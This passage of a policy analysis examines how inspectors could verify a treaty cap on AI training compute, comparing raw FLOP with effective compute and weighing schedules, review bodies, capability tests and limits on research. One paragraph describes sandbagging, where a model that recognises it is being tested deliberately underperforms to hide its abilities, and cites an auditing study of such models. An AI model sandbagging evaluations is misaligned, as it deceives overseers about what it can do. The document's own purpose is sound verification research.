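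Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful. They describe six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence work. They think any one layer could be enough if states fully built it, though many of the technologies are unbuilt or untested against attack. Their proposals are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. At the H100 speed Scher and colleagues give, 2,000 chips would do about 1.6×10^25 FLOP in three months, so a run slightly over a cap of 10^24 FLOP is less than a tenth of that size.

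Measuring in effective compute makes hidden chips a bigger problem. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 raw FLOP. But a developer whose training recipe is ten times as efficient as the reference would reach an effective cap of 10^24 with 10^23 raw FLOP, which the same sixteen chips can do in ten weeks. A raw cap would allow that run, but to enforce an effective cap, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller runs as recipes improve.

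### Before the run

Suppose a developer declares a run of 2×10^23 FLOP and says her recipe is four times as efficient as the reference. Her effective compute would be 8×10^23, just under a cap of 10^24. Inspectors can roughly check the FLOP count against chip records and power use, but those records don't show how efficient the recipe is.

The performance method estimates effective compute from a model's test results, so inspectors can't apply it directly before the model is trained. They could instead ask the developer to train small models with the same recipe. Runs at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would add about 6 per cent to the compute for a 2×10^23 FLOP run, and the inspectors could extend the resulting curve to that size. Reflection AI predicted its own model's loss in much this way. But a developer who wants approval could train the small models with a worse recipe than she plans to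 use. To rule that out, the inspectors would have to compare the code for the trials with the code for the main run. Forecasting would therefore remove the performance method's main advantage, which is that nobody has to show a recipe.

The coefficient method, which multiplies declared FLOP by agreed factors for the techniques used, can give an answer before training, but inspectors need to see the code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes a similar code review to enforce a ban on research. Developers would submit the code for any training on monitored clusters, and reviewers would look for new methods. An AI system could read the code and report only its finding, such as the presence of a new training algorithm, so that human inspectors never see the details. Inspectors would have to be sure that the system reads all the relevant code and that nobody can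 trick it.

Training data is harder to review than code. Scher expects improvements in data to be hard to define and detect, and says methods for proving which data a developer used need more research. In Patel and Han's experiments, six years of improvements in training text saved more compute than six years of improvements in model recipes, so inspectors who read only the code could miss most of the gain.

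A technique that inspectors haven't seen before has no factor in the table. They could count it as 1, which rewards secrecy, or delay the run until they have measured the factor by training small models with and without the technique. Suppose the technique multiplies effective compute by 1.5 at 10^20 FLOP, 1.8 at 10^21 and 2.16 at 10^22. If the trend continues, the factor will be about 3.1 at 10^24. Inspectors who wrote 2.16 in the table would underestimate the effective compute of a run at the cap by 30 per cent.

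Trials like these take little compute. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the capacity of fewer than eight H100s, or roughly 10^21 FLOP. A secret laboratory could do the same with equipment too small for anyone to find reliably. Using the results at scale would be harder, because the largest clusters are the most likely to be monitored, and the laboratory would have to submit its code to use a monitored cluster.

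### While the model trains

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and inspectors could test these. If the multiplier stays constant, effective compute rises in proportion to raw compute. If inspectors test after every 25 per cent increase in raw compute, a model that passes at 99 per cent of the cap will fail the next test at 1.24 times the cap. On a logarithmic scale, that overshoot uses up about 5 per cent of a hundredfold margin, so inspectors could stop this run in time.

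Real training is less smooth. Hernandez and Brown found that many image networks reached their target just after the first cut in the learning rate, so a checkpoint from before the cut can make a model look further from the limit than it is. Thorough tests can take a month, and in that time 1,600 H100s could do more than 4×10^24 FLOP. The developer would therefore have to pause during each test, or the inspectors would have to use a faster measure such as loss.

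A limit in effective compute is hardest to verify during post-training. By Ho and Berg's central estimate, reasoning training raised effective compute about tenfold while probably adding less than 20 per cent to training compute. If inspectors tested after every 25 per cent increase in raw compute, all of reasoning training could fall between two tests. To keep effective compute from growing more than 1.25-fold between tests, they would need at least eleven tests during reasoning training alone, and would have to know in advance when to run them.

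A failed test also means that a model over the cap already exists. The developer can promise to delete it and return to the last checkpoint that passed, but can't prove that no copy remains. If the inspectors keep the model, the developer's government has to trust them with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that such information could by then be among a government's most sensitive, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

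A third possibility is to leave the model where it is and monitor the data entering and leaving the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that takes a digital fingerprint of all this data. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints, but they can later demand that the operator send the data behind any of them to a secure facility for checking. The link to the inspectors passes through an optical splitter, so the operator can see exactly what they receive. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who misreported one record in a thousand.

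The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building over the network, but it wouldn't stop the training itself. Someone else would have to guard the building against hidden connections and build the facility that does the checking. The team hasn't built the device yet, and expects a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

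### Testing the finished model

Inspectors can test the model properly once it is finished. A score above the limit is strong evidence that the model breaks the cap, but a score below it is much weaker evidence of compliance. Scher suggests that a treaty might require models to score below some threshold on tests of AI research skill, but adds that nobody can currently put a reliable upper bound on what a model can do. Scher says test results can only show that inspectors should investigate further.

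Inspectors might underestimate a model's abilities because of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. A developer might train a model to do this, or the model might do it by itself if it can tell when someone is testing it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team built models that hid some of their abilities, and another team tried to identify those models. The experimenters could confirm that the hidden abilities were there, so they knew that a low score from one of these models understated what it could do, but inspectors wouldn't have that confirmation.

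Raw FLOP gives inspectors some protection against sandbagging. The reference recipe is public, so a competent developer who uses 2×10^23 FLOP could get at least that much effective compute by copying it. If her model measures only 5×10^22, she has either wasted three-quarters of her compute or hidden something. Inspectors could use the higher of the raw and measured figures. A developer with a multiplier of 4 could then gain at most a factor of 4 by sandbagging. That would cut a hundredfold margin to 25, the same margin she would have had under a raw cap of 10^24 FLOP.

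### Heim and Koessler's assessment

*Training Compute Thresholds* compares raw and effective compute on six features that a regulator might want.

| Feature | Training compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Imperfectly | As well as the chosen performance measure does |
| Easy to measure | Yes, simply and cheaply | No, with little research and no agreed measure or time to test |
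| Hard to evade | Fairly, since less compute usually means a weaker model | Depends on the measure: loss is fairly robust, but developers can game benchmarks |
| Measurable before development | Yes | No, and forecasts are unreliable |
| Verifiable by outsiders | Yes, without trade secrets | Harder, and may require more proprietary information |
| Tracks the developer's costs | Yes | Yes |

Heim and Koessler add that publishing effective compute next to raw compute could reveal a company's algorithmic progress. For example, if a model used 2×10^23 FLOP and had an effective compute of 8×10^23 FLOP, anyone could work out that its recipe was four times as efficient as the reference. They worry that this would intensify competition between companies.

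Heim and Koessler conclude that companies are best placed to use effective compute for now, since they have the tools and access to measure it. Regulators have no standard method, limited access to models, and perhaps too little expertise. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend against using effective compute for regulation at present, but call for research into standard ways to measure it.

They were writing about thresholds for deciding which models need a closer look. A treaty between rivals is harder to verify, because a government might help its own companies cheat. Since 2024, the companies that used effective compute to schedule their tests have also stopped doing so. But the objection about trade secrets has weakened, because researchers have begun to develop ways to test a model without seeing it.

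### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

Inspectors want to keep their test questions secret from the developer, who wants to keep the model secret from them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking a reported test result in a data centre that both sides trust, which would release only the outcome of the check. Each side would have to believe that the data centre didn't leak its secrets, which might require new hardware or very strict security.

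Confidential computing could reduce how much inspectors need to trust the people who run the site. It uses an enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working prototype on Amazon's cloud, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result with a signature that ties it to fingerprints of the model and questions.

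The model was a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and its numbers had to be stored less precisely to fit it into the enclave. It scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full-precision version on an ordinary graphics chip. Under a cap, that loss of accuracy would favour the developer, unless the inspectors reduced the precision of the reference models in the same way. The enclave was also about a hundred times slower, at 1.84 tokens per second. A test of 200 questions, with 20,000 tokens of reasoning on each, would take 25 days in the enclave and less than six hours on the graphics chip.

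Newer hardware should remove most of that penalty. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times on graphics chips that support confidential computing. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that those chips could not yet protect a job spread over several of them, but by August *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had measured encrypted links between four chips and found that encryption reduced their bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin system extends the protection across a whole rack of 72 chips, which could probably test a very large model.

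For a treaty, the bigger difficulty is trust in the manufacturer. The prototype is only as trustworthy as Amazon, and China is unlikely to accept an American company's signature as proof of what an American model can do. Running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers would make the result more believable, but a flaw in any one of them could leak the model. Ansari points out that Intel's earlier enclaves had repeated security flaws. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concludes that no single technique can give enough assurance that a highly capable adversary hasn't tampered with a chip.

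### Proving the loss without showing the model

A cryptographic proof avoids the need for trusted hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses one to prove a hidden model's loss. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test text, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The developer runs the model on the text and proves that the reported loss is correct.

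Generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds on 512 tokens of text for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters. The auditor could check it in under half a second. These times are sums of measurements of the separate operations on artificial numbers, and nobody has yet timed the whole procedure on a real model. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, which some developers keep secret.

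A loss measured on 512 tokens would be too noisy for a cap. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of about 2 (a rough assumption), inspectors would need 10,000 tokens to measure the average to within 0.02. On the Chinchilla curve at 10^24 FLOP, an error of 0.02 is about 1 per cent of the loss, but it changes the effective compute by a factor of 1.8. Proving this measurement for the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 45 minutes, which is practical. It would also be practical to use a million tokens, which would take three days and reduce the error to 0.002, or about 6 per cent in effective compute.

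A less obvious problem is that Liang and colleagues designed the proof for a developer who wants to exaggerate her model's capability. Under a cap, she wants the model to look weak, and she can achieve this with a valid proof by committing to a weaker model and keeping the strong one secret.

Inspectors have to confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues' design lets the public check this by signing each answer with a fingerprint of the model that produced it. That doesn't help with models that a company or government uses only internally. For those, inspectors need records of the training run itself.

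### Rerunning the recipe

Inspectors can repeat parts of a training run to confirm that the developer trained the model as she declared. She saves the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of the data. The inspectors pick a few intervals at random, start from the saved weights, and check that the declared code and data produce the next set. If they do, the inspectors have evidence for both the FLOP count and the recipe, and the coefficient method needs both. The idea is several years old, but Ansari still classes it as needing research because nobody has a protocol that is both efficient and provably secure. Baker and colleagues list another open problem, how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

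Proving every step cryptographically would avoid the sampling but is far too slow. Liang and colleagues report that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image network with 10 million parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cut this to 17 seconds for a step on 2,048 tokens by proving only a kind of fine-tuning that changes a small part of the model. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days, but proving training on a trillion tokens would take 260 years on one machine.

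Small reruns may be more useful. In a secure joint facility, inspectors could train the developer's recipe and the reference recipe at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and compare the curves. The comparison would give them a multiplier without a table of factors and would help against sandbagging. If the curve for the developer's recipe predicts a loss of 1.95 and the finished model has a measured loss of 2.05, either the recipe scaled badly or the inspectors are testing the wrong model. The largest run would take sixteen H100s a week.

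Researchers already train such models to compare recipes, but rival governments have never done it together. The facility would have to hold the developer's code and a good sample of its data, which are the secrets that the performance method was supposed to protect. Small reruns also provide little evidence about reasoning training if, as Forethought suspects, it works badly below a certain model size.

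### What the answer gives away

Daley argues in War on the Rocks that assurance and secrecy conflict in any monitoring of AI. To check that a run stayed under a compute threshold, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the work the chips were doing. The answers could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Narrower answers leave the monitor with more doubt. Better AI makes both problems worse, because it can infer more from the same data, including data that a rival stored years earlier.

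Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that inspectors should get only the compliance result and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected and kept. He says it is only conjecture whether this can work for frontier computing against a hostile state. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs are attempts to achieve filterability, and they look promising for protecting the contents of a model.

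With effective compute, however, even a pass-or-fail result can reveal a developer's multiplier. Suppose inspectors test checkpoints and report only whether the model is over the cap. The developer with a multiplier of 4 has to stop at 2.5×10^23 raw FLOP. A rival who knows the cap is 10^24, and who can estimate the developer's raw compute from power meters and chip records, can divide the cap by that estimate and get 4. Better cryptography wouldn't prevent this. States could hide the raw total, but they need it to find undeclared runs and to limit sandbagging.

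The rival would learn how efficient the recipe is but not how it works, which a company may tolerate. A government might find this harder to accept, since a series of such figures would show its rival how large its lead was and whether it was growing. The developer could blur the figure by stopping training early at a random point. If she stopped anywhere between half her allowance and all of it, the rival could only narrow her multiplier to a twofold range, and she would give up a quarter of her permitted compute on average.

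## How else could a margin allow for algorithmic progress?

A treaty could keep its cap in raw FLOP, which inspectors can count without learning anyone's training methods, and account for algorithmic progress in other ways. It could lower the cap on a fixed schedule, let a technical body revise it, test the models trained below it, or slow research into better training methods. The MIRI draft treaty combines all of these except the fixed schedule.

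### Lowering the cap by the calendar

In the simplest version, the treaty sets a schedule that lowers the cap by a factor of three every year. Nobody has to test a model or agree on a reference recipe, and developers know their allowance years ahead. A schedule also helps when the great powers disagree. If each has a veto, a scheduled cap keeps falling until they agree to stop it, whereas a cap that can change only by agreement stays where it is.

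Cuts to the cap should be frequent. If training recipes improve threefold a year and the cap is cut only once a year, a tenfold margin shrinks to 3.3-fold just before each cut. Monthly cuts of about 9 per cent would keep the margin above ninefold.

The main weakness is that the treaty's drafters have to guess the rate of algorithmic progress in advance. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year.

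Suppose training becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOP with today's recipe, and states want a tenfold margin. One draft of the treaty fixes the cap at 10^25 raw FLOP. A second starts the cap at 10^25 raw FLOP and divides it by three each year. A third sets the cap at 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, measured relative to today's recipe. For simplicity, assume that better recipes save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

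If efficiency triples every year, the fixed cap loses its margin in about 2.1 years. The scheduled cap and the effective cap both reduce the raw allowance to about 3.7×10^23 FLOP after three years, which keeps the margin at 10. At that rate the two permit the same runs, but the scheduled cap requires no testing.

If algorithmic progress is actually sixfold a year, the fixed cap's margin runs out after about 1.3 years. The scheduled cap falls threefold a year while the danger level falls sixfold, so its margin halves every year and runs out after about 3.3 years. The effective cap reduces the raw allowance to 4.6×10^22 FLOP after three years and keeps the margin at 10, provided the inspectors measure correctly.

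The table shows the margin after three years. A figure below 1 means that a legal run can produce a dangerous model.

| Draft | Efficiency doubles yearly | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency grows sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed raw cap | 1.25 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Raw cap lowered threefold a year | 34 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Cap in effective compute | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When progress is slower than expected, the schedule is too strict. Its margin grows to 34, and developers are barred from training models that would have been safe.

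All three drafts depend on an estimate of the danger level. If danger begins at 3×10^25 FLOP, every margin is 3 on the first day. All three also require inspectors to find undeclared runs. The drafts differ in who has to get the rate of progress right. The drafters do under the fixed cap, which in effect assumes no progress, and under the schedule, which assumes threefold progress a year. The effective cap doesn't assume a rate, but its drafters have to choose a reference recipe and a test, and inspectors then have to measure every developer's multiplier. If inspectors credit a developer with a multiplier of 27 after three years of sixfold annual progress, when the true multiplier is 216, the margin is 1.25, the same as under the schedule.

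If the treaty sets one estimate of algorithmic progress, any error in it is the same for every developer, and any researcher can read the estimate and criticise it. An inspector who makes a separate estimate for one developer has to judge a training recipe that she knows better than he does, and she gains if he underestimates its efficiency.

Past rates may also overstate progress under a cap. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured gain came from changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, which a cap would limit.

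An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this idea. Capability equals algorithm quality, A, times training compute, T, but only while A is smaller than T. After that, better algorithms don't raise capability unless compute grows too, so capability levels off at T² under a compute cap. The model is an illustration and isn't fitted to data. If reality is anything like it, a schedule based on past rates would keep tightening after progress had slowed, so the treaty would need a way to stop the tightening.

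### Tying the limit to the largest run

A limit can also change with the size of training runs instead of on set dates. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives the example of a threshold that is always an order of magnitude below the largest run to date.

Setting the threshold relative to the largest training run works well for reporting duties. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much compute the world will spend on training and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025, with more added each year than the year before. A threshold one order of magnitude below the largest run would capture a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year. (The data cover only notable models, so the true numbers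 are probably higher.) A regulator could plan its staff around that steady number. It would also see the models people have the least experience with, which tend to come from the largest runs.

A cap has to stay a certain distance below the danger level, and the size of the largest run doesn't show where that level is. If a country outside the treaty raised the largest run from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the limit would rise from 10^25 to 10^26, which is the danger level in the example. If every country obeyed the cap, no new run could set a record, so the limit would never move again, and better recipes would use up the margin as they do under a fixed cap. Counting only runs from the past year wouldn't help, because the limit would then fall at least tenfold every year, whether or not recipes had improved.

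### Letting a technical body revise the cap

A technical body that reviews the evidence regularly can correct a wrong guess about the rate of algorithmic progress. The EU's AI Act has a procedure of this kind. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the Act's compute thresholds when necessary, in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that such an act doesn't need the full approval of the European Parliament.

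A treaty could copy this procedure, but would have to use it for a different purpose. Under Article 51(3), the thresholds should "reflect the state of the art", and the Act is aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Heim and Koessler interpret this to mean that the threshold should move as the most advanced models change. The Commission would therefore have a reason to raise its threshold as training runs grow, even though better training methods let the same number of FLOP produce a more dangerous model. A treaty body could, for example, be instructed to keep the cap at a tenth of the estimated danger level.

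Many treaty proposals include some kind of review. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a tenfold margin would shrink to 1.7 by the first annual meeting. If reviews took place every two months, which is closer to the frequency Heim and Koessler suggest, the margin would fall only to 7.4 before the first one.

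The body could use effective compute as evidence when choosing the new cap, but keep raw FLOP as the legal unit. It would measure the multiplier of the best recipe it knows of and divide the cap by it. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the multiplier after two years would be 36 and the new cap would be about 2.8×10^23 raw FLOP. The body would need to measure only one multiplier, using models it had trained itself, so no developer could distort the result by making its own model look weak.

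Besides testing models, the technical body in the MIRI draft would see the code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect this to keep the body more or less informed about any progress that happens despite the proposed ban on research.

A single raw cap still leaves developers with unequal margins. If the body divides the cap by 36 and one developer has a secret recipe with a multiplier of 100, that developer's margin is only 3.6, and the body won't know.

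Either great power could also veto a lower cap, even if the body was right to propose one. A treaty could reduce this risk by combining review with a schedule. The cap would fall by a factor of three each year by default, and the body could propose a faster or slower rate. If the body found that algorithmic progress was really sixfold a year and the states couldn't agree on a response, each year of deadlock would cut the margin by a factor of two, instead of six under a fixed cap.

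Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as the fastest a threshold would need to fall, since better defences could offset some of that progress. This is another reason to let the body slow the schedule.

### Adding capability tests

A third option is to keep the raw cap and also require models below it to pass tests for dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler, and the Institute for Law & AI, recommend a similar filter for ordinary regulation. The EU's law lets a provider argue that a model over the law's threshold doesn't pose a systemic risk.

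Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty along these lines. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable. Under a cap, the tests would have to stop some runs that the compute limit allows. The technical body in the MIRI draft can do this: it can ask for copies of a model during a permitted run and order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour.

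Testing has the greatest advantage over scheduled cuts to the cap when progress comes in a sudden jump. Suppose someone discovers a technique that makes training 20 times as efficient just after the body has revised the cap. The new cap would already be too high, and a schedule that lowers it threefold a year would take more than two and a half years to catch up. A good test can detect the stronger model straight away, whatever made it stronger. It can also measure a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, without converting the result into FLOP.

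But it isn't clear how a body enforcing the cap should respond to a high score. As Anthropic found with its biology tests, a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, so stopping every model that got one would stop many harmless ones. Scholefield and colleagues report that the researcher Righetti would prefer conclusive tests, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Such a trial takes time, and training would have to stop until it was over.

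Miotti and Wasil would make developers prove that their models are safe. Unclear evidence would then count against the developer. But the UK's AI Security Institute has said that current tests can't certify a system as safe, so the rule, taken literally, would block nearly every model.

Al Ramiah and colleagues don't want tests to be the main trigger, because nobody can write a test for a danger they haven't thought of. The FLOP margin is meant to cover those dangers too. A treaty that combined tests with a fixed cap of 10^25 FLOP would lose that protection after 2.1 years of threefold annual progress, and would then depend on the tests alone.

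### Limiting research

As the raw compute allowance falls, under either a schedule or an effective-compute cap, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller runs. If the allowance falls threefold a year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP reaches 10^22 after about 6.3 years. Scher and colleagues point out that the size of cluster inspectors need to monitor shrinks at the same rate. Their limit of sixteen H100s would fall below one H100 within three years.

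Limits on research would slow the fall in the danger level itself. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

One approach is to ration the compute that researchers can use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that eight H100s were enough for about half of them. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would also have ruled out only about half. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4×10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips.

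Rationing may work better than this suggests. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP to develop, largely because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations. Such techniques save time or memory but do little to lower the danger level in FLOP. If the half that the GPT-2 limit would have allowed includes these nine, the limit would have ruled out about two-thirds of the others. The estimates also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale.

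On the other hand, researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. Barnett thinks they might also turn to innovations that help smaller training runs, which weaken a cap the most.

A second approach is to limit the share of a company's compute that goes to research. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a first step in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would regularly report how much of their compute they spend on AI research and development, on safety research and on serving customers, and outside auditors would check the figures. Governments or companies could then set a limit, such as Lifland's example of 10 per cent for AI research and development.

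Lifland mainly argues that delaying training runs without slowing research creates a "software overhang", a stock of better methods not yet used at full scale. When the delay ends, AI could improve very suddenly, and a rival could steal the methods in the meantime. Lifland is writing about companies that want to slow down, and has medium confidence in the post's arguments, but the problem would be at least as serious for a treaty. With today's methods, a state with 1,600 H100s that left the treaty would need about two years to reach the danger level of 10^26 FLOP. If methods improved threefold each year, then after three years it would need less than four weeks. A cap on effective compute wouldn't prevent this, because it limits only the models developers train, and they could still invent better methods.

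To verify the disclosures, auditors would have to check that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that there are no others. They would also have to check that models serving customers aren't also being used for the company's research. They wouldn't need a reference recipe or a benchmark, but they would have to sort work by its purpose. That could be hard, because some safety experiments presumably also teach a company how to train better models.

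A 10 per cent limit could still leave room for a lot of research. A company with 100,000 H100s could use 10,000 of them, which at full speed would do about 3×10^26 FLOP in a year. Barnett found that the compute used to develop innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028 if the trend continued. The company could run about 300 projects of that size in a year.

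The MIRI draft would restrict algorithmic research. Its technical body would prohibit some kinds of work and monitor others, and the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. That is few enough to track, but they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers might escape notice. Each government would also have to show that it had no secret research programme. If AI systems learn to do the research, as Barnett warns, monitoring human researchers will achieve much less.

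Even an imperfect ban would be useful. If it slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a fixed cap with a tenfold margin would last about 5.7 years instead of 2.1. But states couldn't safely lower the cap more slowly in response unless they were sure the ban was working. If they lowered it 1.5-fold a year while secret research kept progress at threefold, the margin would halve every year.
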